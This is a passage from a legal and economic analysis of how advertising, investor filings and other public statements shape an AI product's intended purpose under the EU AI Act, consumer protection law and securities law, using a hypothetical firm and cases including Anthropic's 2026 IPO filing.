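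Because the California law includes the word "functionality", it applies to the chatbot's own messages. Such messages are weak evidence of intended purpose, but a developer can break this law if its chatbot introduces itself as a registered nurse, regardless of what the company states on its website. The developer therefore has to test how the system answers when a user asks whether it is a doctor. The law covers only health professions, so it would not have applied to a "robot lawyer".

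In August 2025, Illinois went further for mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

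In Illinois, a truthful label can still break the law. "AI therapist, not a human" would probably satisfy the California rule, because it does not suggest a licensed person, but in Illinois it still advertises therapy that no licensed professional conducts. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so the seller's description can determine whether a journalling app is lawful. Renaming a therapy chatbot "self-help" would be harder to defend, since the ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it.

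### The EU rules on unfair practices

Under Article 6 of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a commercial practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the facts are correct. The practice must also be likely to cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made, a requirement close to materiality in American law. Article 6 expressly covers information about a product's risks, its fitness for purpose and the results to expect from it.

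Under Article 7, leaving out important information, or giving it unclearly or too late, can also mislead. Like the substantiation rule, Article 12 lets an authority require a trader to prove a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. The directive allows ordinary exaggeration that nobody takes literally. It protects groups such as children by basing the test on how an average member of the group would react.

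The directive protects only consumers. A school misled about a scanner would have to rely on another law, such as the EU directive on misleading advertising between businesses.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, applied these rules to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer. It opened an investigation in June 2025 because it suspected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly, immediately and intelligibly that the chatbot could produce false information. It did not need to find a false claim about the chatbot or an injured user. In January 2026 it announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings, including in Italian. The authority did not find an infringement, so the case shows what one authority expects but does not establish that the original notice was unlawful.

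### Public statements as part of the contract

Directive 2019/770 on digital content gives individual customers a claim under the contract. Under Article 8, an app or online service must have the qualities and performance that consumers can reasonably expect, "taking into account any public statement" by the trader. If it falls short, the consumer can demand a correction and, if that fails, get a lower price or end the contract. The rules generally also cover services that traders provide in exchange for personal data.

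Article 8 also covers statements made on the trader's behalf and by businesses earlier in the chain of transactions. A model developer's statements may therefore count against another company in a contract dispute, even though they do not widen the intended purpose of that company's product. If the developer of the model inside Tessel's assistant advertises that the model never invents sources, Tessel's consumers could argue that they expected the same from the assistant. A court would still have to decide whether that expectation was reasonable for Tessel's product.

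A trader can avoid responsibility for a statement by proving that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, that the statement could not have influenced the purchase, or that the statement had been corrected before the sale in a way comparable to how it was made. Tessel's promise about medicines was on its home page, so a help page that mentions the gap for herbal products is not a comparable correction. The trader can also tell the customer that a particular feature falls short of what people would normally expect, but the customer must accept that expressly and separately, so a sentence in the general terms is not enough.

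### How an accurate claim can widen the intended purpose

Lawyers usually correct an exaggerated advertisement by naming the task, the users and the conditions in which the company tested the product. These details determine a system's intended purpose under the AI Act. A correction that satisfies consumer law can therefore supply better evidence for classifying the product as high-risk.

Workado's detector is a good example, although the FTC's case had nothing to do with the AI Act. Suppose a similar company replaced "98 percent accurate" with "98 percent accurate on student essays" and had sound tests to support the new claim. The claim would probably be lawful advertising in the United States and the EU. But it points to education, and Annex III includes systems intended to detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. An official would have to decide whether essays written for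 marks count as tests, a question the vaguer advertisement would hardly have raised.

Makers of health products face the same problem under US device law. Even a truthful claim that a wristband is clinically accurate can disqualify it from the FDA's wellness policy.

The versions below show how Tessel's wording for its drafting aid would fare under both sets of rules.

| Advertisement | Consumer protection rules | Intended purpose under the AI Act |
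|---|---|---|
| "Get through paperwork faster" | Probably puffery | Names no task, so it proves little |
| "Finds the best candidates" | A factual claim, unlawful without evidence | Selecting applicants, so high-risk |
| "In a test on 2,000 warehouse applications, the shortlist included nine of the ten people our recruiters chose" | Lawful if the test was sound and buyers will use it the same way | Shortlisting for warehouse jobs, so high-risk, with the context specified |
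| "Drafts letters and reports. Not for assessing applicants" | Lawful if the drafting works as described | Office drafting, if all other material agrees |

Tessel's lawyers might propose removing the word "warehouse" from the tested claim to make the product sound less like a recruitment tool. The claim would still describe shortlisting, so the product would stay high-risk, and it would also cover office and medical jobs, which Tessel never tested. If Tessel publishes the accurate version, it should send that sentence to the people writing the technical documentation, because the 2,000 applications are now evidence of what the system is for.

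## Statements to investors

Tessel could also put its claim about 2,000 warehouse applications in a presentation to investors, who would be deciding whether to buy its shares, not its software. It would then be less clear whether the claim helps determine the product's intended purpose under the AI Act. Securities law would also apply, and it can make a knowingly false claim a crime.

### Do investor materials count under the AI Act?

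Article 3(12) covers information the provider supplies in "promotional or sales materials and statements". A prospectus, the document a company publishes when it offers shares to the public, is sales material for those shares, but the definition does not specify whether the material has to promote the AI system itself.

One argument for including investor materials is that Article 3(12) does not specify an audience, and its list of sources includes technical documentation, which customers never see. The aim of the definition also supports including them, because otherwise a provider could describe its product as a drafting aid to customers and as a recruitment tool to investors. The description given to investors might be the more candid one, because lying to them is risky.

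Statements to investors may, however, fall outside the definition. "Promotional or sales" most naturally modifies "statements" as well as "materials", and a provider does not supply its system to shareholders. The definition also serves to tell deployers which uses the provider has planned for, and deployers cannot rely on a pitch deck they have never seen. Investor documents also often describe markets and future products instead of the "specific context and conditions of use" of a system already on sale.

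No guidance or ruling appears to settle whether statements to investors count as evidence of intended use. The list in paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines omits investor materials, but the comma the Commission adds to Article 3(12) and the phrase "overall presentation" leave room for a wider reading. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) advises providers to word their promotional materials, contractual terms and instructions carefully. Providers would be wise to check their investor materials too.

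Statements to investors are better judged by what they describe and whom they reach than by the type of document. A founder's post on a public account usually reaches customers as well as investors, so a post that recommends the product for ranking applicants is promotional in the ordinary sense. An earnings call, in which executives discuss results with analysts, is harder to classify. A customer story told on the call is more clearly promotional if the company repeats it on its website. A prospectus is weaker evidence of promotion, although it may describe a current product precisely. A confidential pitch deck is the weakest evidence, unless sales staff also show it to customers.

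The wristband ruling under EU device law may further limit which statements to investors count as evidence of intended use, because the judges considered only statements about how people use a product. By that reasoning, "recruitment software is a $30 billion market" would not show that Tessel Draft is for recruitment, but "retailers use Tessel Draft to shortlist applicants" might.

Even if an official cannot treat an investor statement as part of the intended purpose, the statement can justify a request for documents that do count. If a pitch deck lists a retailer as a recruitment customer, the official can request the retailer's contract, training material and correspondence.

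### When remarks to investors showed intended use

The closest precedents come from US drug law, under which the FDA may consider almost anything a company expresses about its product as evidence of intended use. In 2013, Marc Beer, chief executive of Aegerion Pharmaceuticals, twice discussed the company's drug Juxtapid on the CNBC investment programme *Fast Money*. The FDA had approved the drug only for use alongside other treatments, and objected that Beer's remarks suggested it worked alone. According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *OPDP Sends Warning Letter Based on Statements Made on Fast Money* (2013), the agency wrote that the remarks "provide evidence that Juxtapid is intended for new uses".

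Aegerion's broadcast remarks about Juxtapid were central to the FDA's case, even though they were addressed to a financial audience. OFW Law's *FDA Margin Call On Off-Label Promotion* notes that the agency had long used representatives' oral statements as evidence of intended use, but calls this application unusually harsh. Levy (2013), in *FDA Takes Aim at a Financial Community Broadcast in New Warning Letter*, expected a dispute over the constitutional protection of free speech, but no court tested the point in that exchange. The FDA closed its file after Aegerion issued a corrective broadcast, according to Pink Sheet's *Aegerion Resolves FDA Warning About Juxtapid Promotion But DOJ Probe Continues*.

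In 2022 the FDA objected to a video interview in which the former chief executive of CytoDyn discussed leronlimab, an unapproved drug the company was testing against COVID-19. He described results in critically ill patients as "really strong". In the full trial, 20.5 percent of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 21.6 percent of those given a placebo, and the FDA found no effect on any of the trial's main measures.

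The interview appeared on the channel of Proactive, a publisher that connects companies with investors, and CytoDyn linked to it from its own website. Koblitz, Levy and Wasserstein (2022), in *Fake News?*, consider it critical that companies pay Proactive to publish for them, at $25,000 a year under its terms. US rules let a company discuss an experimental drug as part of scientific exchange but not promote it, and the payment helped to show that the interview was promotional. The FDA already knew that CytoDyn was testing the drug against COVID-19, so the video mattered less as evidence of the drug's purpose than public statements did in the Aegerion case.

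These letters record the FDA's position and are not court judgments. They concern drugs, and the FDA can consider more kinds of evidence than Article 3(12) lists. A European official could ask the same questions as the FDA, such as who paid for a statement and whether the company republished it, but could not cite the letters as authority.

Investors may also sue over remarks that caught a regulator's attention. In March 2026 the FDA published a warning to ImmunityBio about a television advertisement and a podcast. On the podcast, the company's executive chairman, Patrick Soon-Shiong, claimed that its bladder cancer drug could treat "all cancers". The FDA was concerned about the use he promoted. Within days, an investor filed a proposed class action alleging that he had overhyped the drug on the podcast, according to Bloomberg Law's *ImmunityBio, Soon-Shiong Sued by Investor Over FDA Admonition*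 (2026).

### What securities law does with AI claims

In securities law, the central question is whether a company misled investors about something important to their decisions. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, can bring some charges for carelessness alone. Investors who buy shares in a registered offering can also sue the company over a false registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving intent to deceive.

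The SEC and federal prosecutors have already applied these laws to claims about AI:

| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
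| Presto, restaurant technology (2025) | Its voice AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help, and the first version used another company's technology | Order to stop the violations, with no fine |
| Nate, shopping app (2025) | AI completed more than 90 percent of purchases automatically | The true rate was effectively zero, and contract workers completed purchases by hand | Criminal charges and an SEC lawsuit against the founder |

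Delphia and Global Predictions advised people on investing, so the people they addressed were also their customers. They made the claims partly on their websites, which an official applying the AI Act could treat as ordinary promotional material. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Presto's shares were listed on Nasdaq, and the SEC's case covered statements in its regulatory filings. Nate was a private start-up. Prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $40 million with false claims. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. An indictment is only an allegation, and any outcome would be recorded in the court's docket.

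A false claim about automation can still be good evidence of a product's purpose. Presto exaggerated how much its software did alone, but its statements made clear that the product was for taking restaurant orders. Those statements would be poor evidence of how much people controlled the output. In a case like Nate's, the authority would also have to check whether the product was an AI system at all.

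### Present facts and forecasts

All four cases concerned claims about what a product already did. US law gives forecasts more protection. Under a 1995 statute, a listed company is generally not liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement if it identifies it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, companies that do not yet report to the SEC, or cases the SEC brings.

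A company cannot protect a statement of present fact by combining it with a forecast. For example, in "Our tool ranks applications without human help, and we expect it to become faster," the first half is a claim about the present that the company must be able to prove. Lawyers therefore need to separate the two claims before deciding which rule applies to each.

The same distinction is useful under the AI Act. Classification concerns the system the provider places on the market, so a plan to add recruitment features in two years does not make today's drafting aid a recruitment tool. Officials can use the plan to decide when to review the product again. If the provider adds the features but still describes the product as a drafting aid, the plan becomes useful evidence of the features' intended use.

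### Why risk factors describe misuse

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. Specific warnings also help protect the company, since an investor who received one will find it harder to claim deception if the risk occurs. An AI developer therefore has good reason to tell investors that customers may misuse its models or that its safeguards may fail, even if its advertising mentions neither.

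A warning can mislead investors if the company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had reported no change in its risks after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. A statement in a risk factor that something has happened is therefore often more informative than a statement that it may happen.

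A developer can warn investors about a misuse without intending it. If Tessel warns investors that customers might breach its terms by using its drafting aid to rank applicants, the warning supports Tessel's claim that ranking is outside the intended purpose. Like an exclusion clause, the warning also proves that Tessel foresaw the use.

These sections concern losses to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic told the public little about the risks to everyone else. Harm to job applicants or patients may receive little space if it is unlikely to cost the company much. Officials should therefore not take brief coverage as evidence that a risk is small.

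### Anthropic's 2026 filings

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. It had announced a confidential draft in June, but that notice gave only the facts that SEC rules allow at that stage. A lawyer should not infer anything about a product from what such a notice omits.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's corporate purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This commits the company to a public benefit but does not specify a use for any system. Anthropic also predicted in the filing that AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", a phrase quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). That prediction covers recruitment, credit and education, but it is about AI in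 general and does not present Claude as a tool for any of them.

The commercial figures are closer to the current product. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5, and that 11,900 customers each spent more than $100,000. Investors could test both figures. Rijo also reports spending by business users who do not write code, which supports the view that companies use Claude for general office work. An official would still need to know what that work was before connecting it with Annex III.

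Anthropic's risk factors were more specific about capabilities. ABC News quotes the company's statement that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Anthropic also conceded that others had circumvented its safeguards. These are statements of present fact, and a lawyer could use them to show what the company knew in October 2026. They are not evidence that it intended the models for making weapons, an aim it attributed to "malicious actors".

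The filing also contains evidence of a limit on use. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic refused a term letting the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the company warned investors that the dispute could lose it customers. The AI Act does not cover systems exclusively for military use, so the limit does not affect classification. It is still better evidence of a sincere exclusion than a clause in the terms of use, because Anthropic kept to it despite these consequences.

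Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest any company has published before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company downplayed the danger to sound like a normal business, and that its core business plan is AI that helps to build better AI. The State of AI explains that a full account of the danger gives claimants' lawyers a written admission, but a mild one invites contradiction from Anthropic's own alignment science lead, who has spoken publicly about the risk. The filing's specific statements about models and safeguards are more useful as evidence than its overall tone.

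#### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. The threshold applies if the company observes such a doubling or expects one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic told investors about this in the three versions of the filing.

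| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, on the basis of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

In the November 2 version, the company replaced a possible risk with one that had materialised. The November 10 statement reports as a present fact that Anthropic made the determination, but the determination is based on a forecast. The 1995 protection for forecasts does not apply because this was an initial public offering. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company does not hold it or omits important facts about its basis.

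Outsiders can check only part of that basis. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify the future models or give the size and date of the expected acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, saw internal data, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publishing some forecasts. METR calculated that the company's August figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, just short of a doubling, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

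Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, a day before the final amendment. In it, Anthropic stated that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This does not contradict the filing, which concerns the company's expected progress rather than one model. For the same reason, the filing does not prove that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold.

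The determination is also not evidence of the model's intended purpose, because it describes how quickly Anthropic expects research to advance and has no direct bearing on whether Claude is for recruitment or medical advice. Zinner found no separate announcement of it on the company's website, so anyone who saved only model cards and policies would have missed it. The SEC's public database keeps each amendment with its filing date, which makes changes in wording easy to trace.

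### Comparing investor statements with other documents

An investor statement, a model card and a usage policy can look inconsistent because they cover different things. Before comparing them, a lawyer should check that they concern the same product, version and date, and that the same company made them, because the company that issues the shares may not be the legal provider of the system in the EU. The lawyer can then separate statements about current uses from those about capabilities, plans and risks.

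Suppose Tessel files a prospectus in September 2028, while its usage policy still states that Tessel Draft is "not for hiring decisions".

| Statement in the prospectus | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 300 retailers use Tessel Draft to shortlist applicants" | Tessel knows of the use and presents it as part of its business; check what it told the retailers | The prospectus alone settles the classification |
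| "Recruitment software is a $30 billion market" | Tessel is interested in the market | Tessel Draft is a recruitment tool |
| "We plan to add applicant ranking in 2030" | Tessel may need to reclassify the product then | The present version is for ranking |
| "Customers may screen applicants in breach of our terms" | Tessel foresees the misuse | Tessel intends it |
| "Human resources teams are our fastest-growing customers" | Find out which tasks these teams perform | They use the software to select staff |

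The claim about the 300 retailers is the most serious for Tessel. An official who follows the wide reading of Article 3(12) could treat the claim as part of the intended purpose, and one who follows the narrow reading has a reason to request the sales correspondence. If Tessel's staff taught the retailers to shortlist applicants, that instruction counts toward the intended purpose on either reading. If the retailers did so on their own, Tessel has a better argument that they changed the purpose, although it would have to explain why it advertised their use to investors.

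The model card would help with a different question, whether the shortlists are accurate. If the developer of the underlying model warns in the card that the model is unreliable at comparing people, the warning casts doubt on any claim of accuracy in the prospectus.

Tessel's lawyers should resolve the conflict by establishing what Tessel actually sells to the retailers and correcting whichever document is wrong. If recruitment brings in a large share of Tessel's revenue, deleting the sentence about the retailers could mislead investors about where the money comes from.

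## Whether the rules reward understatement and vague descriptions

Tessel told investors that 300 retailers shortlist applicants with its drafting aid, while its usage policy excluded hiring decisions. A contradiction like this may be an oversight, but it can also be profitable. Under Annex III, high-risk duties depend mainly on the purpose the provider describes, so a provider might avoid the cost of those duties by wording its description carefully. Whether that is profitable depends on what compliance costs, how large the fine is and how likely an authority is to notice.

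### The seller's choice as a sum

A seller whose product suits a listed use can declare the use and pay the cost of compliance, C. It can exclude the use and give up the profit, G, from customers who want that use. Or it can exclude the use on paper and keep selling to those customers. It then keeps G and avoids C, but there is a probability p that an authority will catch it and impose a fine, F. The expected fine is p × F.

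Excluding a use only on paper costs a developer less than declaring it if p × F is less than C. It is more profitable than actually withdrawing from the use if p × F is less than G.

Suppose, for illustration, C is €400,000, F is €15 million, and Tessel earns €600,000 from hiring customers before compliance costs. The table shows Tessel's profit from those customers at three different probabilities of detection.

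| Tessel's choice | Formula | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the use | G − C | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Exclude it in earnest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclude it on paper | G − p × F | €450,000 | €150,000 | −€150,000 |

A paper exclusion is the most profitable choice when the chance of detection is below about 2.7 percent. Between 2.7 and 4 percent, declaring is more profitable, but a paper exclusion still earns more than withdrawing.

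If the hiring customers were worth only €300,000, declaring the use would lose money. An honest seller would then leave the market, while a dishonest one would stay if it thought its chance of being caught was under 2 percent. Buyers looking for a cheap recruitment tool might find mostly non-compliant sellers.

This calculation assumes that the seller cares only about money and can estimate p. Many companies comply because the law requires it, so the result measures the strength of the temptation but does not predict what a given company will do.

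### How large the fine can be

Article 99(4) of the AI Act caps the fine for a provider that breaches its high-risk duties at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since the July 2026 amendment, the lower figure also applies to "small mid-caps", which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover.

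The table keeps C at €400,000 and assumes the maximum fine.

| Annual turnover | Type of company | Maximum fine | Paper exclusion is cheaper than declaring if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | SME | €300,000 | Any value, even 100% |
| €50 million | SME | €1.5 million | 27% |
| €140 million | Small mid-cap | €4.2 million | 9.5% |
| €300 million | Large | €15 million | 2.7% |
| €1 billion | Large | €30 million | 1.3% |

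For the company with €10 million in turnover, the largest possible fine is smaller than the cost of complying. If the fine were the only consequence, it would save money by ignoring the rules even if it were certain to be inspected. At this level of C, the same is true of any SME with turnover below about €13.3 million.

The amendment also weakened deterrence for mid-sized companies. Before July 2026, a company with €140 million in turnover faced a maximum fine of €15 million, so a paper exclusion paid only if the chance of a fine was below 2.7 percent. It now pays if that chance is below 9.5 percent. The amendment also lets these companies use simplified technical documentation, which reduces C and makes declaring more attractive. The net effect depends on whether the simpler paperwork saves enough to offset the drop of more than two-thirds in the maximum fine.

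These are caps, and authorities may impose much less. Under Article 99(7), they must consider whether the infringement was intentional and any "losses avoided", which seems to cover the compliance costs a provider saved. But no aggravating factor can take the fine above the cap, and Article 99(1) requires member states to consider the economic viability of smaller companies. If an authority fined the €300 million company €1.5 million instead of the maximum, the paper exclusion would pay off whenever the chance of a fine was below 27 percent.

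Providers that mislead an authority when it asks for information face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, again whichever is lower for smaller companies. For the €10 million company, this adds at most €100,000. Together, the two fines would equal the illustrative cost of compliance.

The Act has a specific fine for misclassifying a system to escape the rules, but it applies only to providers that claimed the exemption for minor tasks. If a provider instead excluded high-risk uses only on paper, an authority would probably have to use the general fine for breaching high-risk duties and treat the intent to circumvent the rules as a reason to increase it.

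Small developers of general-purpose models don't get the lower cap. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A company with €10 million in turnover could owe up to €15 million for a misleading answer about its model, but at most €300,000 for selling an undeclared recruitment tool.

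### What compliance costs

The published estimates of C differ by a factor of more than twenty. In the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues added the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures that providers of high-risk systems must have. They estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

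The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, combined such figures in 2021 and concluded that a small business with €10 million in turnover might pay up to €400,000. Researchers behind the Commission's study objected that this treated the worst case as normal, since many companies already have a quality management system. Both sides were estimating the cost of a draft law, several years before the technical standards that will determine much of the compliance work.

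More recent figures are hard to apply to a single product. The German AI Association (2026) cites the Commission's projection that its simplification package will save businesses up to €5 billion in total by 2029. In its proposal for the amendment, which the Council of the EU published, the Commission warned that late standards and guidance could significantly increase compliance costs.

Under the Commission's low estimate, C is at most €14,500. A paper exclusion is then profitable for a large company only if the chance of detection is below 0.1 percent, and for the €10 million company only if it is below about 5 percent. The incentive is therefore strongest for a small company that has no quality management system and wants to sell one high-risk product. A company that already has such a system for medical devices, or that can spread the system's cost over ten products, has much less to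 gain.

### What the fine leaves out

A provider caught with an undeclared high-risk system must also bring it into compliance or stop selling it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority can order the provider under Article 79 to withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. Article 83 adds a slower procedure for missing paperwork. A provider that excluded high-risk uses only on paper will have no entry in the EU database and probably no technical documentation, and the authority can take the system off the market if the provider does not correct this.

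These orders change the result for the small company. If it has to spend €400,000 to comply after the authority catches it, or loses €400,000 in profit by having to withdraw the product, being caught costs €700,000 instead of €300,000, and the paper exclusion pays only if p is below 57 percent. The orders hardly matter for the €300 million company, since €400,000 adds little to a fine of €15 million.

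Liability to injured people adds a further cost, whether or not an authority notices anything. Suppose that risk management and testing would reduce the chance of a €5 million compensation claim from 4 percent to 1 percent. That reduction would be worth €150,000 to the company, lowering the net cost of compliance from €400,000 to €250,000. Even before counting the cost of an order to comply, the small company would gain from a paper exclusion only if the chance of detection were below 83 percent.

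This deterrent is strong for software that prioritises emergency patients and weak for recruitment tools. The EU's product liability directive does not cover the loss of a job opportunity, and a rejected applicant who claims discrimination will usually sue the employer rather than the provider. In recruitment, the provider's temptation to understate therefore depends mostly on p.

Nobody has measured how likely authorities are to catch providers that avoid the high-risk duties, because those duties have not begun. Article 99(11) will require member states to report their fines to the Commission every year. These reports will eventually show how many providers the authorities catch, but not how many they miss. Some features of the Act should make detection more likely. Anyone can complain to an authority under Article 85, and EU law protects employees who report infringements. Competitors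 that have paid to comply also have a strong reason to report those that have not.

Other features of the EU AI Act make understatement harder to detect. Article 80(8) encourages authorities to use the EU database when they choose what to check, but only providers that admit a listed purpose have to register. A provider that claims the minor-task exemption is therefore easier to find than one that denies the purpose. Article 86 allows people to ask for an explanation of decisions involving high-risk systems, so rejected applicants could reveal a hidden recruitment tool by asking employers to explain their decisions. But an employer that believes the seller's statement that the tool is not for recruitment will think it owes them no explanation.

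The seller's sales methods also affect p. A video of the product ranking applicants gives an authority nearly all the evidence it needs. A demonstration on a private call leaves much less, so paper exclusions suit companies that sell to a few large customers better than those that depend on advertising.

### Why silence should count against a seller

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the related question of whether sellers reveal bad news when no law requires them to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that under certain conditions they do.

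Suppose each seller knows its product's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, and buyers know only that qualities are spread evenly. A seller may stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers would at first value a silent seller's product at the average, 50, so every seller above 50 gains by revealing its quality. Buyers then realise that the remaining silent sellers are all below 50 and value their products at 25. This gives sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to speak, and the process continues until only the seller of the worst product has no reason to. Buyers can therefore treat silence as an admission of low quality.

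This result depends on several assumptions. Ronald Dye (1985) considered what happens when buyers don't know whether the seller has information. If half of the sellers in the example have never tested their products, buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller is ignorant or concealing something, so sellers who know their quality is below about 41 can hide it by staying silent. Robert Verrecchia (1983) supposed that disclosure itself harms the seller, for instance by helping competitors. If the harm is equivalent to 10 points, every seller below 20 stays silent.

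Both exceptions apply to AI systems. A provider of a general assistant may not know whether its customers rank applicants with it, so an official cannot be sure that a silent provider is hiding anything. Disclosure also has a cost, because a provider that admits a listed use must pay C. The law imposes this cost, whereas in Verrecchia's model it comes from the market. The more the high-risk duties cost, the more providers will prefer to say nothing.

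Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines treats a broadly presented system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, so silence counts as an admission. Providers with no interest in hiring or credit scoring then have a reason to say so, which makes those that remain silent look more suspicious. This would restore Grossman and Milgrom's conclusion.

The sellers in the original model could not lie, however. A buyer can check a disclosed test result, but nobody can check at the time of sale whether a seller means its exclusion clause. A company that intends to keep its hiring customers can copy the clause from a company that doesn't. The clause is informative only if a dishonest seller would lose something by including it, for example if the software blocked applicant ranking or the seller had to turn down a tender.

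#### Why vague language survives

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) examined statements that cause the speaker no direct loss and that nobody can verify. In their model, a better-informed sender describes a situation to a receiver with slightly different interests, who then decides what to do. They found that the sender can communicate only in broad categories, which become broader as the two parties' interests diverge.

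Suppose that a product's risk lies between 0 and 100, and that the provider always wants the official to underestimate it by 10 points. If the official believed exact figures, a provider whose product had a risk of 60 would report 50. The official would learn to distrust exact figures, which would then convey no information. In the standard version of the model, the provider can credibly communicate only whether the risk is below or above 70. If the provider wanted the official to underestimate the risk by 25 points, the official would learn nothing from its reports.

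Broad descriptions such as "a versatile assistant for business" persist partly because providers have little to gain from precise ones that officials would doubt. The law also makes vague language safer, since praise that makes no factual claim cannot be false, while a specific claim needs evidence and may establish an intended purpose. Penalties for false statements, however, give officials and buyers a reason to believe specific claims, because a provider risks punishment for making them up.

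Providers also speak to several audiences. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons (1989) showed that a sender can be more truthful in public than in private, because a message that would mislead one audience may harm the sender with the other. If Tessel can describe its product only once, a description modest enough to satisfy an official will put off recruiters. Tessel avoids this by calling the product a drafting aid in its terms and a hiring tool on sales calls. The Commission is trying to make providers use one public message by demanding descriptions that are coherent across all materials.

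### What paragraph 12 still rewards

Paragraph 12 removes most of the benefit of vagueness, but it is much less effective against a provider that describes a narrow use in writing and then demonstrates broader ones.

Suppose Tessel replaces the video of its assistant ranking thirty job applications. In the new video, a manager uploads thirty supplier quotations, types in criteria and receives a ranked list with a reason for each score. The terms, home page and help pages clearly state that customers must not use the product to assess job applicants. Any personnel manager who watches the video will see that the assistant would rank CVs just as easily.

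The exclusion would probably hold. Tessel's text is concrete and consistent, and its example shows a use that Annex III does not list. An official could argue that the presentation "effectively provides for" hiring, but that argument would apply to almost any demonstration of document ranking. Tessel keeps many of its hiring customers, who may take on the provider's obligations by changing the product's purpose.

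Suppose a competitor sells an assistant "for any office task" to accountants, excludes no uses, and has no hiring customers. Under paragraph 12, the competitor's product is high-risk and Tessel's is not. The competitor can easily fix this by adding an honest exclusion, so the rule does it little lasting harm. But less scrupulous companies can also learn from the rule which documents to change to avoid the high-risk classification.

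Tessel's position is legally arguable. A tool that ranks quotations is useful to people who never hire anyone, and a provider should not become responsible for every use a customer could find for its tool. But an honest Tessel and a dishonest one would publish the same video and terms. They would differ in what sales staff tell customers and in how the company responds when it learns that retailers are ranking applicants.

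### Tesla's two descriptions

It is harder to find evidence that companies understate uses or describe them vaguely to avoid legal duties than evidence that their descriptions are incomplete. Showing a legal motive would require signs that the company knew more than it wrote and that the wording spared it a duty. Tesla's dealings with California are the closest example, under rules similar to those based on intended purpose.

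SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving in at least some conditions. The level depends on the manufacturer's design intent. California requires a permit to test vehicles of Level 3 or above on public roads, and permit holders must report collisions and the times a human had to take over.

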